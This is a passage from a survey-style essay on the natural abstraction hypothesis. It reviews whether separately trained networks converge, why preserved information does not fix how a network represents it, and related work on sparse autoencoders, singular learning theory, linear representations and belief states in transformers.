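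One reader of Wentworth's posts proposed training a network to find latents directly. The network would receive observables from a well-understood system, such as the Ising model's grid of magnets, and output a latent. To find a small mediator, training would penalise any dependence that remained between the observables given the latent, and too much information in the latent. Researchers could then compare the latents from different networks with each other and with the variables physicists use. The reader expected ordinary networks to learn the same latents only if they were trained on several different tasks, because a network with one task does not have to learn anything that task doesn't require.

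None of the work above reports mediation and redundancy errors for a latent in a large trained network. Measuring these errors would show how close a real network comes to meeting the theorem's conditions. Most evidence people cite for natural abstraction is indirect and comes from comparing networks with each other.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

Researchers have long noticed that networks trained separately, sometimes with different architectures, develop partly similar internal structure. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that the same features recur across networks. They gave examples such as neurons that detect edges and curves, but called their evidence anecdotal. In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further, proposing in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes, including image and text networks, are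 converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Cifuentes summarises three explanations for why different neural networks might learn similar representations. Training may favour simple solutions, larger networks can represent more of the possible solutions and so are more likely to have some in common, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Cifuentes finds it unclear how far the hypothesis holds, but reads most results as showing that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge in some respects.

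How similar two networks look depends on the measure of similarity. Suppose one network stores an object's brightness in one neuron and its size in another, while a second network stores their sum and their difference. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would find no exact match, but a linear map would match the networks perfectly. For example, brightness is half the sum of the second network's two activations. If a third network stored both values in encrypted form, neither method would find a match, even though its activations would still determine brightness and size.

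All three networks would satisfy the translation theorem. The theorem sets no limit on how complicated the translation may be, so a low similarity score doesn't refute it. A high score shows that the networks store information in a similar form, which the theorem doesn't imply.

The strongest criticism comes from Stakenborg (2026), who accepts in *An Ontology of Representations* that convergence is real but attributes it to shared training data and to biases that neural networks have in common, such as a preference for simple and smooth solutions. The data reflects what people choose to photograph and write about. A model of images and a model of text can both learn about cars, for example, because people often photograph and discuss them. Models trained only on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might learn quite different concepts.

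She also thinks that the best-known examples are unrepresentative. Edge detectors are close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image, so it is not surprising that networks agree on them. There is much less evidence that networks agree on higher-level concepts such as dogs. Researchers also tend to report the features they recognise, and may overlook neurons that respond to an odd mixture of things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

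A defender of convergence can reply that these differences would disappear if networks learned from enough kinds of data. Stakenborg doubts this, partly because people would still have designed the instruments and chosen what to record. She also argues that physics uses different theories at different scales, which do not always connect smoothly, so data from every scale might not lead to a single set of concepts.

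She criticises the natural abstraction hypothesis but accepts the mathematics of natural latents. The theorems also imply that shared data matters, because they assume that Alice and Bob agree about the distribution of the same observables, and different observables can have different natural latents. Suppose every photograph in a collection carried one of two watermarks, and either half of a photograph was enough to tell which. The watermark would then be part of the natural latent over the two halves, although it carries no information about the scene. Two networks that learned to recognise it would have converged as the theory predicts, but on an accidental feature of how someone assembled the collection.

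To test the hypothesis, researchers therefore need to vary what the networks have in common.

| What the networks share | Possible causes of similar representations |
|---|---|
| Data and architecture | Natural latents, the selection of data, the architecture |
| Data only | Natural latents, the selection of data |
| Architecture only | The architecture |
| The same underlying variables, seen through different instruments | Natural latents |

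Similarity between vision networks trained on the same photographs belongs in the first two rows, so it can't be used to distinguish natural latents from the other causes. Comparing image and text models is closer to the last row, but people selected both kinds of data and, as Stakenborg points out, much of it comes from the internet. PIRAMID plans a cleaner experiment with artificial data, which lets researchers change the hidden variables and the geometry of the inputs separately.

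One reader of Stakenborg's post described experiments that partly supported her. The reader had trained a model to recognise which things tend to occur near each other in a sequence. When the model could memorise its training text, it reached 97% accuracy but learned nothing that transferred to new material. On a text too large to memorise, the same model reached only 42.75% but sorted passages from unseen novels into coherent groups. Convergence is therefore not automatic, since a model with spare capacity may memorise instead. However, shuffling the sequence reduced the signal by 95%. The reader also found that the same kind of signal worked on both text and gene expression, and raised one score from 0.534 to 0.902, where guessing would get 0.5.

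The reader took the last two results as evidence that the structure of the world also constrains what models learn. The results suggest that the model used real structure in the order of its data. But a training method can work in two fields without producing the same concepts in both. These figures also come from a brief comment, not a full study.

### Image models or language models

Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers should mostly study image networks, and calls the field's focus on language models a mistake. He ultimately wants to understand patterns in the physical world, such as trees and people. Pixels have a fairly simple relation to those things, whereas words are already high-level representations that people have produced. If researchers find a relation in a network's internals between the human and dog parts of its pictures, they can infer something fairly directly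 about where people and dogs are likely to be relative to each other. A statistical relation between the words "human" and "dog" is much harder to interpret in physical terms.

Several readers of *The Plan − 2024 Update* disagreed. One argued that images are messier data than text, since a picture is a grid of coloured dots that shows a three-dimensional scene from a single angle, while the writer of a text has already turned much of the scene into concepts. Wentworth replied that this conversion is one of the main things he wants to understand, and that an interpreter who starts from text skips it.

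Another reader argued that the choice between images and text matters little for the questions researchers can currently answer, such as how a network comes to divide into modules or how it corrects errors in its activations. The reader thought the answers were probably much the same for both kinds of data. Wentworth saw this as a sign that the field has concentrated on what happens inside networks and neglected how it relates to the world outside them. He expects that gap to be easier to close with images.

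The better choice depends on the claim being tested. Either kind of network can be used to test the theorems themselves, as long as researchers can specify the observables and measure the errors. Text is less suited to testing the hypothesis that human concepts are natural, because training a model to imitate human writing pushes it to learn those concepts whether or not they are natural. Finding them in a language model therefore proves little. Photographs reduce this problem but do not remove it, because people choose what to photograph. Data from a physical simulation would reduce it further, which is an advantage of the fluid project.

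There is also a practical argument for language models. Some readers reported that interpretability methods work better on larger and more capable models, which are often language models. Others expected larger models to be harder to interpret. As a compromise, one reader suggested trying Wentworth and Lorell's ideas on image models far larger than necessary, if someone would pay for the computing power.

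Results from image models might not carry over to the language models that people most want to understand. Wentworth worries more that results from today's networks might not carry over to future ones. His example is the move from a model that simply continues a text to a much larger one that in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other. The words would then relate very differently to their effects on the world, so a finding about the first model might be of little use for the second.

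## Why preserved information does not explain learned representations

The Telephone Theorem and the theory of natural latents limit what information a good predictor can lose. Someone studying the internals of a trained network also needs to know how the network represents that information. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth accepts that neither result addresses this question.

### Starting from the world or from the mind

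Wentworth distinguishes two approaches to natural abstraction. The *territory-first* approach looks for properties of physical systems, such as the chaotic collisions in a gas, that make certain summaries useful to any observer. The *mind-first* approach starts with a trained network. Researchers would work out how patterns in the data become fixed in the network, repeat this with other architectures and datasets, and look for rules that hold across all of them.

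Rules for how networks store the structure of their data would help even a researcher who didn't know which abstractions to look for. The researcher could use them to read that structure from a network and learn something about the world, just as a person who knows how a record's groove encodes sound can play a record they have never heard.

Most of the work on the Telephone Theorem and natural latents has been territory-first, and Wentworth lists several gaps in it. Natural latents don't specify the laws that relate high-level variables, how to write a summary down, or how to generate a realistic low-level state from that summary. He considers the mind-first approach even less developed.

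### An argument in four premises

The hope of reading a network with the help of natural latents rests on an argument like this one:

1. The environment has natural latents over the observables in question.
2. The activations of a network that predicts well determine those latents.
3. Training stores the latents in a compact and regular form.
4. The network uses that form to compute its output.

If all four premises held, a researcher could search the activations for the regular form, read off the latent, and change the network's behaviour by editing it.

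Whether the environment has natural latents is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the observables. If it does, the theorem about mediators and redunds supports the claim that activations determine those latents, with an error that depends partly on the prediction loss. The theorems don't support the claims about form and use. *Natural Abstractions* pointed out in 2023 that no theorem had yet shown that a process such as training or evolution leads learners to natural abstractions.

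Even the claim about activations holds for many untrained networks. By redundancy, the input alone determines the latent, and these networks preserve this information, as the injective transformers do. Erik Jenner, one of Lang's co-authors on the review, described a simpler case in a comment on a post by Wentworth. In his example, every layer has the same number of neurons as the input, the weights are random, and each neuron applies a one-to-one function. A random square matrix is invertible with probability 1, so one can reverse every layer and recover the input. The output therefore determines every natural latent that the input does, even without training. Raw inputs and random networks both have this property, so it can't explain what training did.

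The review illustrates the problem with a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Like encryption, it keeps all the information in its input but makes it unusable. People who predict that networks will learn human concepts usually mean that translating between the network's concepts and ours will be fairly easy. Mutual information can't express this, because it doesn't depend on how hard a message is to decode. Wentworth agreed with the criticism.

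### Four questions about a stored variable

Researchers can ask four separate questions about a variable inside a network, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Measure how much uncertainty about the variable the activations leave |
| In what format? | Find the simplest kind of function that recovers it, such as a weighted sum |
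| Does the network use it? | Change the variable in the activations and see whether the output changes to match |
| Why did training produce it? | Compare untrained networks, and vary the data, the architecture and the training method |

The small art project shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a network sees Alice's picture and predicts Bob's. Let G record whether Alice's picture has a green line, and let P record whether it has a purple line. Bob's picture always matches hers on the green line, and the purple line is irrelevant to his.

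One possible layer stores G in one neuron and P in another. A second layer stores P in one neuron and whether G and P match in the other. Both layers determine G. A probe can read G directly from the first layer. In the second, no weighted sum of the two activations correlates with G, so a linear probe that looked for such a correlation would find nothing.

In the first layer, a probe can also read P perfectly. But the network can predict Bob's picture well without using P, so flipping P in the activations may not change the prediction. P may be there only because the random starting weights passed it on and training never removed it. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it or that training put it there.

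### Readable features in random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether *sparse autoencoders*, a popular interpretability tool, can distinguish learned structure from structure that was there before training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept.

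They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main autoencoders trained on 100 million tokens of text, had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, and could use 32 features at a time. Heap and colleagues compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model with its original starting weights;
- the model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the average and spread of the trained weights;
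- the same, but with the trained tables that convert tokens into activations and back left in place.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's usual encoding each time it appeared.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter language model described each feature after seeing text that activated it. Using only the description, the model then judged whether highlighted tokens in other text activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models did relatively worse.

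The trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens their features responded to. In the trained models, this range was wider in deeper layers, as one would expect if those features represented more abstract concepts. Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens and did not become more complex with depth. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure, since any one passage involves few of the possible words and topics, and that random networks may largely preserve this sparsity. This may not hold for other data. An earlier study of chess games found that autoencoders recovered meaningful structure considerably better from trained transformers than from random ones.

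The experiment shows that a high average readability score is poor evidence of learning unless a random network scores much lower on the same test. The features of trained models could still be meaningful.

### Limited bandwidth

One way to connect preserved information with learned form is to suppose that a network has little room to spare. Let Λ be an exact natural latent over X1 and X2, and let L be a message that mediates exactly between them. L then determines Λ, so

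H(L|Λ) = H(L) − H(Λ)

If L has at most δ bits more entropy than Λ, it contains at most δ bits of information beyond Λ. When δ is zero, L and Λ determine each other, so L must be the natural latent, up to relabelling. If the limit is too tight for an exact mediator, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* searches for the latent with the least mediation error.

The argument depends on training producing small messages. Wentworth proposed a reason why it might in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (2023). He contrasted a family of twelve in a tiny house, who all know what the others are doing, with fur trappers scattered over half of Montana, who rarely hear from one another. He hypothesized that a network starts out like the trappers, with almost no information passing between its parts. Training would then have to build every link in a channel, so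 channels would carry as little as possible. Channels that cross the whole network would carry only what distant parts of the environment share.

Jenner replied to this post with a counterexample to the starting assumption, an invertible network. Wentworth largely agreed that a random network passes on information in a form that is hard to use. He suggested calculating the mutual information for someone who doesn't know the weights. The output looks scrambled to that person, like an encrypted message to someone without the key. However, he wasn't sure that anyone could compute this mutual information in practice.

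Wentworth also identified a loophole in which training might strengthen an unnecessary channel along with a useful one if the same weights affect both. Large networks have plenty of spare capacity, even at low numerical precision. A bandwidth limit could therefore explain which facts a narrow layer keeps, but not how it encodes them, because encrypting a message changes its format without changing its entropy.

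### Singular learning theory and gradient descent

Singular learning theory deals with the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, the mathematician Murfet describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics with assumptions weak enough to produce non-trivial results about neural networks. A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the data, so a function that many settings compute gets a larger share of the total probability.

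For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. If both weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, their product is about 11 times as likely to be within 0.001 of zero as within 0.001 of one half. This is because the product is close to zero whenever either weight is.

For a large number n of training examples, the total probability of a region of weight settings is roughly proportional to

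e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

Here L is the lowest average loss in the region, measured with natural logarithms, and λ is the *learning coefficient*, which is smaller when more settings do nearly as well. If two solutions have the same loss but coefficients of 10 and 12, with 1,000 examples the first is about a million times as probable as the second.

This gives a reason to expect simple internal structure, but λ measures the network's weights and doesn't identify any part of the environment. Wentworth thinks the theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary foundation, but that it doesn't directly answer the question about representation. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theory's predictions become exact for any fixed network given enough data, but objects to relying on them for systems with as many dimensions as neural networks.

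Another objection, from a reader of Wentworth's update, is that real networks learn by gradient descent, which takes small steps from its current settings and never compares all possible settings. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place. The reader estimated that gradient descent would need about e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c depends on the training method. If c were 0.1, this would be about 10⁴³ steps. If the network could instead learn the solution in 20 chunks of 50 parts, each of which lowered the loss by itself, about 3,000 steps would be enough. The reader didn't derive these estimates rigorously, but parity is a well-known example of a problem where partial solutions don't help. Gradient descent can't learn the parity of a large, unknown subset of bits in any practical amount of time.

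Natural latents can be equally hard to learn. Let X1 and X2 each consist of 100 random bits, and suppose that the parity of a particular 50 bits in X1 always equals the parity of a particular 50 bits in X2. This parity is an exact natural latent. The lowest possible loss for predicting X2 from X1 is 99 bits, and a network that doesn't use the parity can reach 100 bits, only one bit more. Gradient descent would most likely stop at that loss, leaving a network that never computes the natural latent.

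### How linear concept directions form

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study the format of representations using pictures that vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The difference between the average activations for red squares and red circles gives one direction for shape, and the difference between those for blue squares and blue circles gives another. If the two directions are the same, the network represents shape linearly, regardless of colour. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

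Shape and colour can also interact, as when the activations depend on whether a picture is one of the matching pair "red square or blue circle". Let ν be the strength of this interaction divided by the strength of shape alone. The cosine is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). If νx is the ratio for the network's inputs and νy the ratio for its targets, the cosine at the end of training is

(1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

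For example, with νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04, the cosine is 0.6 in the inputs, 0.92 in the targets, and 0.82 in the trained network. If either ratio is zero, the final cosine is exactly 1. The final cosine affects how well a probe transfers between colors. A probe trained on red shapes might misclassify 2.3% of blue shapes when the directions are parallel. At a cosine of 0.82, it would misclassify about 5%, other things being equal.

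The formula applies to a two-layer linear network whose last layer is always optimal for the current activations, when the data meet certain symmetry conditions. The theory also covers deeper networks, in which the directions become more nearly parallel. In nonlinear networks, the function that each neuron applies to its summed input makes the directions less parallel. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the function helped probes generalise.

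Of these candidates, this theory comes closest to deriving how training produces a format. It also shows that natural latents alone can't determine that format, because recoding the inputs one-to-one leaves every natural latent unchanged but can change νx and therefore the angle between the directions. The theory takes shape and colour as given. It doesn't explain why a network would pick out those concepts from unlabelled data, or establish whether they are natural latents.

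### Belief states in transformers

A *belief state* is a summary of the past that is as good as the whole past for predicting the future. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in a transformer trained on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. An observer who sees only the outputs can assign a probability to each hidden state. The three probabilities add up to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle. Each new output moves the point, and the reachable points form a fractal.

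The researchers trained the transformer only to predict the next token. They found a two-dimensional part of its activations whose shape closely matched the fractal, and the match was associated with lower prediction loss. A linear map was enough to recover the probabilities, so the result concerns the format of the information as well as its presence.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the mathematics behind this geometry. The probability of any future sequence is a linear function of η, the vector that represents the belief state. A network can therefore calculate predictions easily from a linear copy of η. But the equation doesn't require the network to store η in that form, since later layers could decode a scrambled copy first.

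In later work, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) examines how transformers handle several hidden variables at once, using two agents that respond to each other's outputs. If each agent has ten hidden states, a full table of joint probabilities has 100 entries. The paper proves that if the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent as evidence arrives, so two lists of ten probabilities hold the same information as the full table. It also reports separate linear representations of these beliefs in trained transformers. The paper's general hypothesis about such networks includes the claim that these representations affect the network's output, but the proof does not establish this.

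A triangular pattern can also appear when a network isn't representing the relative probabilities of three possibilities. For example, three features that respond to the beginning, middle and end of a sentence may together trace out a triangle. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls such patterns tiling artifacts. Its main test is whether a point's full position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single feature does. Only one of the clusters it examined had support from both this kind of prediction and an intervention on the network.

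Belief states are mediators between past and future, so they determine any natural latent over the two, but they can contain much more. Ordinary training may not reliably produce them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes an extra training objective to encourage them, in which the transformer also learns to predict its own next hidden state. The stability results Cifuentes proved apply to real networks only if those networks contain the kind of model the results describe.

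### Diagrams that agree and interfaces that leave room

*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, a post of early-stage ideas, begins with a robot that has to catch a ball. It needs variables that it can use to predict where to move, and tracking every pixel from its camera would be wasteful. A good summary should give the same answer whether the robot updates the full state and then summarises it, or summarises first and then updates the summary. If F updates the full state x, s summarises it and G updates the summary, this requires

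s(F(x)) = G(s(x))

For a ball in flight, position and velocity together satisfy this equation, but position alone does not, because two balls in the same place can be moving in different directions. The condition is promising because it involves the laws that relate variables, which natural latents leave out. However, the complete state and a constant also satisfy it, though a robot can't use a constant to determine whether it has caught the ball. An encrypted summary satisfies it too if G is changed to match, so the equation doesn't determine the summary's format. Wentworth reports that applying such diagrams to neural networks gives some surprising approximate solutions, including sparse activations, but he doesn't think they address the main question directly.

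For a sense of what an answer might look like, he points to *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, while warning that it is probably not the right approach. The sketch imagines training two electronic components in series so that a 0 at the input gives a 0 at the output and a 1 gives a 1. The voltage between them must carry the bit, but the convention is open. Very high and very low voltages could both stand for 0, and middling ones for 1. Once the acceptable voltages at the input (A0), in the middle (A1) and at the output (A2) are fixed, each component can vary without affecting the other. If θ1 and θ2 are their parameters and H is the logarithm of the number of settings that work, then

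H(θ1, θ2 | A0, A1, A2) = H(θ1 | A0, A1) + H(θ2 | A1, A2)

The sketch guesses that training ends up with a convention for which this total is close to its maximum.

In a simple example, such a rule determines how many voltages represent each bit value, but not which ones. Suppose two components are connected in series, and each is a table that assigns one of ten output voltages to each of ten input voltages. At the circuit's input and output, four voltages mean 0, four mean 1 and two mean nothing. Allowing more voltages for each bit value between the components gives the first component more ways to succeed, but it also gives the second more inputs to handle correctly. The best compromise is four voltages for each value, which allows about 270 times as many working settings as one voltage for each. But there are 3,150 ways to choose which four mean 0 and which four mean 1, and they all do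 equally well. In a real circuit, some conventions would be easier to build than others, which might break the tie.

One reader objected that real tasks leave little room for a choice of this kind, because a network can almost always use a spare parameter to lower its loss slightly, if only by memorising another training example. The reader suggested looking at one input at a time instead. A circuit that stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can vary freely on most inputs, because most are unrelated to the tower. Tracking which parts of the network can vary freely on which inputs might then reveal its separate skills and facts.

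### Objections to the programme's reach

Some critics doubt that a theory of this kind can cover concepts in general. One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few particulars to the most general principles. The reader thought the theory lumped together different things, such as a particular rigid body and the general category "tree". Natural latents apply to both, over different observables, but this shared definition doesn't explain why people use the two kinds of concept so differently in thought and language.

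Another reader compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy, and guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much as Wentworth and Lorell to the understanding of concepts. The first critic strongly disagreed with the comparison, and the second later said the number might be closer to 1,000. Both numbers are guesses, but the objection still counts against any claim that the theory is nearly complete, though less against Wentworth's description of natural latents as a first foothold.

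Whether information is redundant depends on the variables used to describe the system, which raises a further difficulty inside networks. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position reveals the side, so this information is redundant. The particles' centre and the distance between them describe the same system equally well, but the distance doesn't reveal the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth relies on physical locality to choose between such descriptions. Locality helps much less within an ordinary network layer, where neurons have no natural positions and a concept may correspond to a direction across many of them.

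Other critics argue that some concepts depend on the mind that holds them. One reader suggested that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less so for an AI. A possible answer is that human minds are part of the environment. If two large audiences nearly always agree about whether a joke is funny, its funniness is approximately a redund over their reactions. A model that explained both sets of reactions would therefore contain this information, even if it had no sense of humour.

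The critic also worried about how people's values would change as they grew wiser and reflected on them. That change seems to depend on how human minds work, and an AI may not learn a concept of what people would ultimately value unless someone teaches it. Another reader replied that getting a system to have a concept is a different problem from locating the concept inside it. A mind built like a human one is more likely to contain the concept, but that doesn't make the concept any easier to locate.

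Human limitations may explain some of the regularities that the theory aims to derive from the world. Wentworth asks why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether this format is natural for high-level descriptions in general. One reader's explanation was that people can't follow many interacting causes at once, so they draw diagrams only where a few causes are enough. A diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98 °C and not −96 °C would need far too many arrows, so chemists simulate the molecules and draw a diagram of the program instead. Another reader thought that a textbook could explain the freezing point to within about ten degrees using rules of thumb and comparisons with other molecules. If the first reader is right, the format of human explanations is a poor guide to how a network with a much larger working memory would organise the same facts.
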